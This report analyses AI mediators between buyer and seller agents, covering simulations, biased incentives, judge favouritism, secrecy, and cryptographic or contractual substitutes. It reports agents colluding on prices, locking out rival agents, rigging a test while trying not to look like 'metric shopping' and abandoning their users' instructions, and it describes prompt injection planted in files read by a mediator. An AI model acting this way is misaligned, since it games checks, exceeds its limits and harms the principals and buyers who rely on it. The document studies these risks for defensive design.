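Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, kept a mediator in every conversation and varied the parties. Their system, AgentMediation, ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. DeepSeek-V3 played everyone. The mediator proposed a solution, the parties discussed it for up to five rounds, and the mediation succeeded only if every party accepted the final version. With no set styles, 82% succeeded. The researchers then gave a style to one party, chosen at random, or to all of them:

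| Style | One party has it | All parties have it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

One competing party reduced the success rate from 82% to 29%. The pattern was similar but less extreme with a different model, GLM-4-Plus. Every dispute was mediated, so we can't tell from these figures how much the mediator contributed, but it could not make up for parties determined to compete. In *ProMediate*, too, accommodating parties with no mediator gained more agreement than competing parties with the best mediator.

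Designing both agents to accommodate each other could hurt their principals. Accommodating parties accepted 97% of settlements but rated their satisfaction at 53 out of 100, compared with 61 for collaborating parties. Chen and colleagues interpret this as surface agreement between parties who gave up things they wanted. A mediator that aimed only for a high settlement rate would favour accommodating parties. A principal also can't choose the other side's style.

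Letting parties reconsider their style helped in some cases. In a smaller test with 100 disputes, it raised the success rate of parties with an avoiding style from 36% to 85% with DeepSeek-V3. For parties with a competing style, the rate barely changed with DeepSeek-V3 (8% to 9%) but rose from 18% to 44% with GLM-4-Plus. This remedy only requires changing the agents' own instructions, but its effect depends on the model.

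The mediator's final solution also seems important. In another test of 100 disputes, removing the closing stage, in which the mediator writes that solution, lowered the success rate from 92% to 61%. Adding more rounds of bargaining made little difference. When two agents keep exchanging similar offers, one clear proposal from the mediator may therefore help more than extra time to talk.

### Why simulated people are weak evidence

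Simulated people are often easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that GPT-4o, when simulating customers, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, while real customers were polite in 15.3%. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, found far fewer misunderstandings, interruptions and similar problems in simulated meetings and debates than in real ones. When they told the models to include such behaviour as often as people do, the models overdid it. A mediator tested on these simulations might face too few or too many of the problems it is meant to solve.

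Simulated disputes differ from disputes between people in other ways too. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) ran the jersey dispute between pairs of language models and compared the results with 248 disputes between people. The models expressed more anger than people did, but with less variety. Pairs running Gemini 2.0 Flash ended in a walkout 53% of the time, while pairs running Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did. Even a good mediator could hardly reduce walkouts among the Claude pairs, so the result of testing whether a mediator prevents walkouts depends heavily on which model plays the parties.

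Matching the human settlement rate wouldn't solve this problem. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of simulated players can reproduce a human group's overall level of cooperation even when the individual players don't react to each other as people do. Simulated disputes could likewise end in a deal as often as real ones even if the parties responded to a mediator quite differently from people.

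These simulations are not much better as evidence about AI agents. The parties are language models, but researchers tell them to act like people with a certain personality or conflict style. A company's AI purchasing agent would have a budget, tools and a principal to satisfy, and nobody would tell it to avoid conflict for its own sake. The results may still reveal habits of the models themselves, such as how they react to interruptions, but researchers would need to repeat the tests with agents that have real tasks.

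### What might carry over to two AI agents

Keeping the first deal as a fallback carries over best to AI agents, because it depends on a rule rather than on human psychology. Software can hold two agents to their deal while they consider a replacement. A mediator could also interview both agents in seconds, but the agents might misjudge what their principals want, as agents did in Project Swap.

A mediator might also have less to improve in a deal between AI agents. The people selling a web domain mostly settled the price and stopped, but a designer can tell an agent not to sign until it has agreed on payment, delivery and fees. A confidential interview would then be worthwhile mainly for learning what the agents had reasons to hide, such as the buyer's deadline.

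Timing matters for agents too, but the warning signs may be different. Hale and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings rose with the disputants' frustration, which two purchasing agents may never express. A mediator could instead watch for offers that have stopped changing, or for an agent repeating a question that the other doesn't answer. The results for conflict-avoiding parties suggest that the mediator should stay silent while the agents are still making progress.

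Calming the parties is the benefit of mediation least likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent has no known equivalent of the anger that makes a person give up a refund to punish a seller. Tone could still matter between agents, since warm agents reached more deals in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. But a designer can ask for polite messages in each agent's instructions, or have software rewrite insults before they arrive, without giving a third party any say over the terms.

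## A mediator with aims of its own

In most of the studies so far, researchers gave the mediator a single aim, such as raising total gains or keeping the peace. A company that supplies a mediator also wants to make money from it, and its interests can conflict with those of the parties.

Suppose a sales platform puts its own AI mediator between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and charges the seller a $200 commission on each completed sale. A used packaging machine is priced at $9,000, and the seller has another customer who would pay $8,000 for it. The machine is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it fits the buyer's production line and $5,000 if it doesn't, and there is a 60% chance that it fits. Only the mediator sees both companies' technical files, so only it can tell whether the machine fits.

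### A fee for every completed sale

When the machine doesn't fit, the buyer should refuse it, because it would lose $4,000. But the platform earns its $200 either way. Over ten such negotiations, two policies compare as follows:

| | Recommends only machines that fit | Recommends every machine |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sales | 6 | 10 |
| Platform's commission | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Seller's gain after commission | $4,800 | $8,000 |
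| Buyer's gain | $6,000 | −$10,000 |
| Total | $12,000 | $0 |

The losses from the four bad sales cancel all the gains from the six good ones, yet the platform earns $800 more. The buyer's right to refuse doesn't help, because the buyer doesn't know which machines to refuse.

The platform profits from recommending every machine only while buyers trust it. A buyer's agent that knew the mediator did this would value a recommended machine at $8,000, the average. The seller needs at least $8,200 to match its other offer and pay the commission, so no sales would go through and the platform would earn nothing.

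A platform could end up with such a mediator by accident. A language model doesn't collect the commission, but if the platform's staff try several versions and keep the one that closes the most sales, they may select one that recommends bad deals.

The platform could instead charge $120 per negotiation, whether or not a sale follows. This would bring in as much as honest mediation does now, without rewarding the platform for closing a sale. Or it could keep the commission and promise to cover the buyer's loss if a recommended machine doesn't fit. A bad recommendation would then lose the platform money on average if the buyer's claim had more than a 5% chance of success. Nobody appears to have tested either remedy with an AI mediator. A simple experiment would be to give the mediator files that show a bad fit and vary only what its instructions say about fees.

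### Why a biased mediator can be easier to believe

A commission can also distort what the mediator tells the seller about the buyer. Suppose the machine fits, and the buyer is equally likely to have $8,600 or $10,000 to spend. The seller names one price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. If the seller asks for $10,000, it gains $1,800 half the time, or $900 on average. If it asks for $8,600, it always gains $400. Without advice, the seller therefore asks for $10,000, and half of the negotiations fail.

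Now suppose the mediator estimates the buyer's budget and is right 80% of the time. A seller that believed these estimates would ask for $10,000 after a high estimate and $8,600 after a low one. It would make a sale 90% of the time, and its average gain would rise to $920.

But when the estimate is high, an honest report earns the platform only $160 on average, because one buyer in five can't pay $10,000. A false report of a low budget guarantees the sale and the full $200, so a mediator that serves the platform will always report a low budget. The seller will learn to ignore it, and half of the negotiations will fail again. A commission of 2% of the price has the same flaw, since a false report earns $172, compared with an average of $160 for an honest one.

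In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) analyses this problem in disputes between states. A mediator that cares only about preventing war will always warn that the other side is ready to fight, so its warnings carry no information. A mediator that partly shares the listener's interests is easier to believe when it advises holding back, because it would recommend a larger demand if it thought one would succeed.

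The same is true of the sale. Suppose the seller knows that the platform owns 5% of the seller's business. When the estimate is high, honesty is now worth $232 to the platform and lying is worth $220, so the seller can believe the mediator when it recommends a lower price. But the bias can't be too strong. In Kydd's model, a mediator that cares too much about the listener's demands will encourage a large one even when the listener would be wiser to hold back.

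Honest advice can still lead to fewer deals. If only one buyer in five could spend $10,000, a seller without advice would ask for $8,600 and every sale would go through. With honest estimates, it would ask for $10,000 whenever the estimate was high, and 16% of sales would fail. Similarly, Kydd's 2002 draft shows that mediation can raise the risk of war when a party would otherwise have made a large concession.

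Kydd illustrates the theory with two cases. In 1982, the American mediator Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, correctly warned Argentina's leaders that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but they didn't believe him. In 1999, an envoy from Russia, which sympathised with Serbia, persuaded Serbia's leader to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. These cases fit the theory but hardly test it, since months of bombing could also explain why Serbia accepted.

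Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* finds that a mediator biased towards either side is ineffective at building trust between them, as is one that cares only about cooperation. A mediator with a limited bias can still build trust if it wants to protect its reputation for honesty.

A platform would do better to commit to a public rule than to buy a stake in the seller. If the seller could verify that the mediator always reported its true estimate, the platform would earn an average of $180 per negotiation, compared with $100 when nobody believes the mediator. The mediator in the game of strong and weak parties depends on the same kind of commitment.

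The right to refuse a biased mediator protects a party less than it seems to. In Kydd's model, a party may accept a mediator that favours its opponent because refusing would suggest that it had something to hide. For example, a buyer that refused the platform's mediator might appear to have $10,000 to spend.

### Do language models favour their own family?

A mediator can also be biased without a financial motive. Suppose both agents draft delivery terms and the mediator picks the better draft. If the mediator and the seller's agent run models from the same company, the mediator may prefer the seller's draft.

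Studies of language models as judges support this concern. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from doctors and rank all eight answers to each. To separate favouritism from quality, the study compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, when they weren't shown which model had written each answer. Showing them the names reduced the bias by about 0.09 places.

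Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. Across four older open model families, judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Familiar wording may be part of the reason. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

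A judge doesn't always favor models from its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was slightly harsher on Qwen models than other judges were.

These results support using a mediator from a different supplier than either agent's. But the order of the options may matter more. In the tests by Awuni and colleagues, judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. A platform can check for this by asking the mediator twice, with the drafts in both orders, and treating a changed answer as a tie. Neither study involved a negotiation, so the size of the bias when a mediator chooses terms is unknown.

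### A higher total at one side's expense

A mediator can be impartial and still make one party worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two companies choose agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The payoffs, with the first company's listed first, are:

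| | First: cheap | First: strong |
|---|---|---|
| Second: cheap with tool | 3.90, 3.90 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| Second: cheap | 4.62, 3.85 | 3.41, 4.81 |
| Second: strong with tool | 4.05, 2.36 | 2.82, 4.64 |
| Second: strong | 4.84, 2.24 | 3.91, 4.23 |

The first company does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other chooses. Each gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model and the total rises to 8.47, but the first company gains 0.72 while the second loses 0.05.

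The tool lowers the total because it costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the value of the deal. The second company uses it anyway because the tool also shifts about eight percentage points of that value to the company. A platform that took a percentage of each deal's value would have a reason to allow the tool, since the platform would share in the extra 0.24 without paying any of the 0.91.

The first company could make up for the second company's loss by paying it 0.10 in return for the ban. They would then end up with 4.52 and 3.95, and both would be better off than before. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest changing the mediator's goal to protect each party, either by requiring that no party loses or by penalising large individual losses. A right to refuse would have a similar effect, because the second company could reject the ban until the first offered to pay.

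The example is part of a wider argument that mediation should start before the agents meet, when principals decide which models, prompts and tools to use. Each principal's best choice depends on the other's, so two sensible choices can work badly together. A mediator that enters only when the agents start talking is too late to change those choices. Besides banning options, a mediator that starts earlier could offer discounts, recommend pairs of agents or share information that individual companies lack.

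To test this on real data, Madmon and Tennenholtz used the average results of 13 language models that had bargained with one another in an earlier benchmark. If each side chooses its model freely, the only equilibrium pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073. They then calculated the effect of two interventions:

- **One family only:** both sides must choose from Google's Gemini models, excluding the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash. The total rises by about 11%.
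- **Recommendations with vouchers:** the platform draws a pair of models at random, using fixed odds, and rewards the parties for following its recommendation. The total rises by about 30%, or 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

The first result is fragile. If Gemini 1.5 Flash stays on the list, a second equilibrium appears in which both sides choose it and get less in total than they would with a free choice. A list of approved models could therefore lower the total instead of raising it if it includes even one poorly chosen model.

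Both figures are predictions from past bargaining results, and they depend on principals knowing those results and responding rationally. They also cover only the two sides' combined results, so one side may have lost. A platform that sells Gemini models would have its own reasons to require their use. If the platform published the data behind such a rule, principals could check whether the rule served them or the platform.

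Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that markets sometimes correct themselves and that intervention can do harm. They call for ways to identify when mediation is needed.

### Deals that harm outsiders

Even a deal that benefits both parties can hurt people who have no say in it. Suppose several companies sell packaging machines through the platform. If the mediator advises all their agents on pricing, it could help them keep prices high at the buyers' expense.

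AI agents can already collude without a mediator. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

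A mediator would probably make collusion easier, because it could act as the private channel, suggest a price to each seller, and notice when one undercut the rest. However, no experiment appears to have compared collusion with and without a mediator, and agents that collude by watching a public list may not need one.

Banning private messages would not be enough, for the same reason. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend that platforms look for suspicious patterns across all sellers, such as prices that rise together, and suspend the agents involved. They argue that the rules must require such controls, because companies profit when their agents collude. They cite German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by about 36% in places with two or three competitors after stations adopted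 pricing software, even though the programs could not communicate directly.

The platform's fee affects how hard it will look. With a 2% commission, the platform earns $20 more when the price of a machine rises from $9,000 to $10,000. With a flat fee of $200 per sale, it gains nothing from higher prices and loses money when they drive buyers away. An outside regulator has no such conflict, but it needs access to the platform's records.

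Training may also matter. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which Claude formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

### Truces that abandon the principals

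Agents can also reach an agreement that fails the people they represent. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were deliberately getting in their way, and began to shut down one another's programs and lock one another out.

Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

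Some truces were less welcome. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to "be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

Those instructions were incompatible, so at most one user could get what they wanted. But the agents settled the matter without asking any of the users. This would count as a success if success were measured by peaceful endings.

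A neutral mediator could have chosen the tests, so that no contestant could slant them. But a mediator rewarded for reaching a settlement would have little reason to object to a slanted test that everyone accepted. In the packaging sale, it might persuade the buyer's agent to give up a warranty the buyer had insisted on, to close the sale.

The principal must therefore have the right to refuse, as well as the agent. Reid and colleagues recommend human approval for large or irreversible commitments, and a cooling-off period before transactions become final. Both slow trade, and a person who approves hundreds of deals a day may stop reading them. The buyer could instead list the terms its agent must not give up and have software block any deal without them.

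### One mediator with both sides' secrets

The mediator needs both companies' files to judge whether the machine fits. It may also learn that the buyer could pay $10,000 and that the seller's other offer is only $8,000. If it reveals either figure, even by accident, one side can lose most of its gain from the deal.

Language models are prone to such accidents. Reid and colleagues point out that developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, so the models don't reliably keep track of who may know what. They cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models that summarised meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions. They also cite research that found models became worse at keeping secrets as conversations grew longer. Those tests included older models, and a summary gives a model more room to disclose private information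 than a yes-or-no answer about a machine does.

The platform could run a separate copy of the mediator for each side. Each copy would pass on only the technical details needed to check the fit, in a form with fixed fields. Neither copy could then reveal the other side's budget by mistake, because it would never have received it. If the mediator also proposes a price, some part of the system still has to combine both sides' figures.

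A trusted mediator also gives attackers a way to reach both parties. The seller, or someone who had tampered with its files, could hide an instruction in the machine's manual for the mediator to report a perfect fit. The buyer's agent might ignore such a claim from the seller but believe it from the mediator. Reid and colleagues describe how malicious instructions can also spread between companies if they include a command to pass them on. They cite researchers who found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

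The marketplace simulation could not test this risk, because its mediator was a program that nobody could mislead. For language models, Reid and colleagues recommend filtering incoming files and then having a separate model that can't take actions rephrase them before the main model reads them. They also suggest giving each agent as few permissions as possible. A mediator that can recommend a sale but can't sign contracts or move money will do less damage if someone takes control of it.

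Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way. When two agents deal directly, one may catch the other's error, but both may accept an error from the mediator. Reid and colleagues describe four AI agents organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

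A mediator from another supplier gives only partial protection against shared mistakes. The agents in the AI Village ran models from several companies, and the false belief spread anyway. Reid and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, and the same reasoning applies to a mediator that checks the agents' work. But having the two companies' engineers talk directly and confirm the fit before payment would be a more independent check than adding another model.

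### How to audit a mediator

A party can easily discover some of these failures. The buyer will find out that a machine doesn't fit when it tries to install the machine. But a seller that asks for $8,600 because the mediator reported a low budget may never learn that the buyer could have paid $10,000. Someone has to examine the mediator's records to detect the false report.

An audit can deter lying even if it covers few negotiations. In the pricing example, a false report earns the platform $40 more than an honest one. If an auditor checks one negotiation in 20 and always detects a false report, any fine above $800 makes lying unprofitable on average. The auditor would have to compare the estimate with what the mediator told the seller, so the platform would need to record both in a log that it couldn't later change. Reid and colleagues note that a language model's written reasoning doesn't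 always match how the model reached its decision, so that reasoning is an imperfect record.

Test cases avoid some of this difficulty. An auditor could give the mediator files for a machine that clearly doesn't fit and see whether it recommends the sale. To check for partiality, the auditor could run the same negotiation twice, swapping which side's agent comes from the mediator's model family. To check for leaks, the auditor could give one side a secret and search for it in everything the other side receives. Reid and colleagues also suggest repeating tests while telling the mediator different things about whether anyone is watching, since a mediator that behaves well only under observation would pass an ordinary audit.

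Research on human mediators supports the view that the risk of exposure makes a mediator more believable. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, builds on Kydd's model and argues that mediators from democracies are more credible because the press is more likely to uncover their deceptions. For AI mediators, the individual tests are well established, but nobody appears to have measured whether the prospect of an audit changes how a platform designs its mediator. The parties should also choose the auditor, because an auditor that depends on the platform for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems.

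## Doing the mediator's work with secure hardware, cryptography or contracts

An audit can expose a mediator that leaks secrets, but it can't undo the leak. This matters most when the secret is for sale. A buyer's agent can't price an invention without seeing how it works, but after the agent has seen it, the buyer can use the invention without paying. An inventor who expects this won't reveal anything, and the sale fails. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can detect the misuse and prove it in court.

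In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that the two sides' agents meet inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's data even from the computer's owner. The environment can also issue an attestation, a signed proof of which program it is running.

### How the sale works

1. The inventor and the buyer each decide whether to use the hardware. If either refuses, the inventor keeps the idea secret and there is no sale.
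2. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
3. Inside the hardware, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
4. Each agent accepts or declines.
5. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, the program deletes everything, and neither principal sees what the agents said.

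Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment, but $400,000 if the inventor develops it alone. A sale adds $600,000. In the model, the agents split this gain equally, so the price is $700,000. In general, the inventor's share of the full value is (1 + *a*)/2, where *a* is the fraction of that value the inventor could earn alone.

Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure and a sale at this price are the only equilibrium if the agents serve their principals perfectly and the hardware is secure enough for an invention of that value. The inventor gets $700,000 instead of $400,000, and the buyer gains $300,000 instead of nothing.

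The proposal works because the buyer's agent can inspect an invention, but it can't inspect a reservation price, and secure hardware doesn't make it harder for an agent to lie about one. The model avoids this problem by assuming that both agents know what the inventor could earn alone. If only the inventor knew, the inventor's agent could claim that this amount was $600,000 and push the price up to $800,000. The Myerson-Satterthwaite limit on trade between parties with hidden values therefore still applies.

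Careless agents are a bigger problem than Stephenson and colleagues suggest. They argue that the buyer's budget limits overpayment, while the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. But in their model, the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the inventor's exact share. If the buyer's agent is equally likely to offer slightly too much or too little, half the deals fail, however small the errors. Adding a margin to the offer would solve this when errors are small. If they never exceeded $10,000, the buyer's agent could aim for $710,000, which is $10,000 above the inventor's share, and every deal would close.

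### What the parties must trust instead

The parties no longer need to trust a mediator, but they have to trust the companies that make and run the hardware. Attackers sometimes find flaws in secure chips. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the secret among five cloud providers, so that recovering it requires shares from at least three.

They also estimate how valuable a secret this could protect. They assume that three colluding providers face a 4.4% chance of detection, and that detection would cost each of them $7.5 billion, the value of its whole secure-hardware business. Each provider's expected penalty is then about $330 million, which is more than its one-third share of the secret's value as long as the secret is worth less than about $1 billion.

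They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the answer depends heavily on them. If detection cost a provider only a tenth of that business, the limit would fall to about $100 million. One breach might also expose many inventions at once, so the limit should apply to their combined value. The threat of lost business also does not deter an outside hacker.

Cryptography can prove single facts about an invention without revealing the rest, which would avoid the need for special hardware. But the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. In the paper's example, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, then discovers that the product is an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, since learning that something is possible may be enough to help a rival.

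### Agents don't use the protection well

The theory predicts that an inventor's agent will reveal everything once it is safe to do so. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models as sellers of ten inventions, in 2,000 runs. A judge model scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything:

| What the seller's agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
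|---|---|
| They were not secure | 0.303 |
| They were secure, with no way to check | 0.445 |
| They were secure, and a check confirmed it | 0.468 |
| They were secure, but the check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed, but their responses to a successful check varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 with no check to 0.640 with a successful one, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. On average, the effect of the unsupported claim of security was about six times what the successful check added. A dishonest buyer could therefore get many agents to reveal more just by telling them they were safe.

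The agents didn't run in secure hardware, and the check was simulated. But an agent sees only the text of a claim and the result of a check, so real hardware might look much the same to it. Bottazzi and Park also tried confidential negotiation in the board game Diplomacy. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances, though Bottazzi and Park had expected more.

A designer could take this decision away from the agent. The inventor's software could verify the attestation and, only if the check succeeded, hand over the invention with instructions to disclose it in full. None of the four set-ups tested this.

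### Replacing private advice with encryption

A mediator that only gives private advice is easier to replace. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) showed how two parties can generate the advice themselves, without a third party or special hardware.

Take the earlier game of Chicken, in which a mediator's private advice raised the drivers' expected total from 9.33 to 10.5. The drivers, A and B, can write the mediator's odds as four equally likely rows:

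| A's instruction | B's instruction |
|---|---|
| Swerve | Swerve |
| Swerve | Swerve |
| Go straight | Swerve |
| Swerve | Go straight |

They need to pick a row at random in such a way that each learns only its own instruction. Suppose 1 stands for "swerve" and 0 for "go straight". The basic protocol has four steps:

1. A shuffles the rows, encrypts every entry with a scheme that only A can decrypt, and sends the list to B.
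2. B picks a row, which it can't read. It scrambles A's entry again so that A won't recognise the row, adds a secret random number to its own entry, and sends both back. The encryption scheme lets B make these changes without decrypting anything.
3. A decrypts both entries. It can read its own instruction, but B's is still hidden by the random number. If B added 57 to a 1, A sees 58, which tells it nothing. A sends the 58 to B.
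4. B subtracts 57 and gets 1, so it swerves.

These steps alone would let A cheat by encrypting "go straight" for itself in every row. Dodis and colleagues therefore have each party prove that it followed the steps, without revealing its secrets. The full protocol takes only five messages.

A party could also stop as soon as it had read its own instruction. If either party stops early or fails a proof, the other punishes it by choosing the action that most limits the cheater's payoff. In Chicken, the other driver goes straight, so the cheater gets at most 2. Following an instruction gives an average payoff of at least 14/3, so a driver does worse by cheating.

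Dodis and colleagues prove that two parties can match the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium in this way, and that neither can gain more than a negligible amount by cheating. They assume that the parties can't break the encryption, can talk before they act, and know all the payoffs. The result doesn't cover the game of strong and weak parties, in which each side has its own secret.

The proof also relies on the threat of punishment, even where punishing would hurt the punisher. In Chicken the threat is believable. A driver who expects the other to go straight will swerve, which makes going straight the punisher's best choice. Dodis and colleagues say the full version of their paper extends the result to a stricter kind of equilibrium in most games of interest. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) argues that the original analysis is too weak for a game played in stages,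 and offers a new protocol with a stronger guarantee. But that guarantee covers only averages of Nash equilibria, so it excludes the 10.5 in Chicken.

### Why two parties need the encryption

Through plain conversation, two parties can reach only an average of Nash equilibria, because both hear every message. Each can still choose its action at random afterwards, but that choice can't depend on anything the other has kept secret. Each party's action must therefore be a best reply to what it expects the other to do given the shared record, so the pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium.

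Encryption avoids this problem by hiding information within the shared record. B holds A's encrypted instruction and could decrypt it with unlimited computing power, but not in any reasonable time, so B remains unsure what A will do.

Larger groups don't always need encryption, because some members can hide information from others. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) summarises results showing that four parties without private information can replace a mediator by talking, and that three can do so if they can punish a cheat. Two agents could recruit two helpers, but they would then depend on two outsiders instead of one.

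### Contracts and escrow

Private advice can't solve a social dilemma, but a contract can change the incentives without anyone acting for the parties. Suppose two agents facing the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma each deposit 1.5 points with a program, and a party that defects while the other cooperates forfeits its deposit to the other:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
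| Defect | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

Each party now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any deposit above 1 has this effect. In this respect the contract is stronger than delegation to a mediator, which gave two parties that expected each other to defect no reason to change. But both parties must first agree to sign the contract, and the program must be able to detect who defected.

That last condition is easy to meet in a game but often hard in a sale. With escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Software can check that a data file has arrived intact, but not whether a packaging machine fits a production line. Someone has to inspect the machine, and the contract has to define what counts as fitting.

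Wyse and colleagues point out that an outside authority can intervene correctly only if it knows what the agents agreed. A contract written in code leaves less doubt about what that was. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes a project in which language models negotiated agreements and turned them into smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. He argues that nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement, but if that is true, any mistakes in the contract will be enforced too.

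Language models make such mistakes when the future is uncertain. Sajja and colleagues had pairs of models negotiate catering contracts without knowing how prices would change or how much food would spoil or go missing. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings produced contracts that would benefit both sides, and a simple negotiating program did better. The models also tended to leave out terms for setbacks unless the prompt asked for them. Automatic enforcement would hold both sides to these contracts even if a shortage made them impossible to fulfil.

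### Evidence for a dispute

A court or arbitrator can deal with events that the contract didn't provide for, but needs to know which terms applied. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (June 2026) describes an open standard for recording them. Before an agent pays, it retrieves the terms and computes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the fingerprint matches the one quoted for the deal, the agent pays, and the payment record includes the fingerprint. Each side keeps a copy of the terms, which can also name the governing law and a procedure for disputes.

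If the seller later produces a version without a warranty, the buyer can show that its fingerprint doesn't match. This settles which text the agents accepted, but not what an unclear term means or whether the machine met it. The association itself notes that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. The protocol's advantage over a mediator is that it plays no part in the negotiation and can't delay or block a deal.

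Smart contracts also lead to disputes. In July, the American Arbitration Association announced a specialist panel for these disputes in *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026). Arbitration costs money and takes time, so for a $20 purchase a small deposit or a refund policy may be more useful than the right to bring a case.

### Britain's programme for agents without intermediaries

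The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting nearly £50 million into tools of this kind. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out the aim of letting agents make contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries". One reason is that a shared platform between agents can see everything and control the rules and fees. Another is that the tools could make new agreements possible, such as a loan application in which the lender can prove it has deleted the applicant's financial history.

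ARIA treats secure hardware and cryptography as complements. Secure hardware is practical today, but its guarantees are weaker than cryptography's, so it suits deals with less at stake. Cryptography is still too slow for many uses, so ARIA would reserve it for simple calculations or for valuable deals where the overhead is acceptable.

The programme will test these tools in an Arena, a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run organisations that trade, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects it to open in early 2027. It plans to score agents on both completing their tasks and obeying their security rules, so an agent couldn't win by closing deals while leaking secrets.

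ARIA also recognises that agents could use these tools to collude against people. Two sellers' agents could fix prices inside secure hardware, where a regulator could not read their messages. The regulator could still look for prices that rose together.

### Which tasks still need judgement

The substitutes cover a mediator's tasks unevenly:

| Task | Substitute | Main cost | What still needs judgement |
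|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets | Secure hardware | Trust in its makers and operators | Whether the program is safe to use |
| Coordinating | A joint coin toss, or the encrypted protocol if advice must be private | A few extra messages | Which outcomes to allow, and with what odds |
| Enforcing | Deposits, escrow or automatic contracts | Money tied up in advance | Whether a party kept an unclear promise |
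| Finding a good proposal | A formula or fixed rule | Missed deals that the rule didn't anticipate | What else the parties might value |
| Correcting a conversation | Role forms and price limits | Some errors go unnoticed | Whether a change of position is a mistake |

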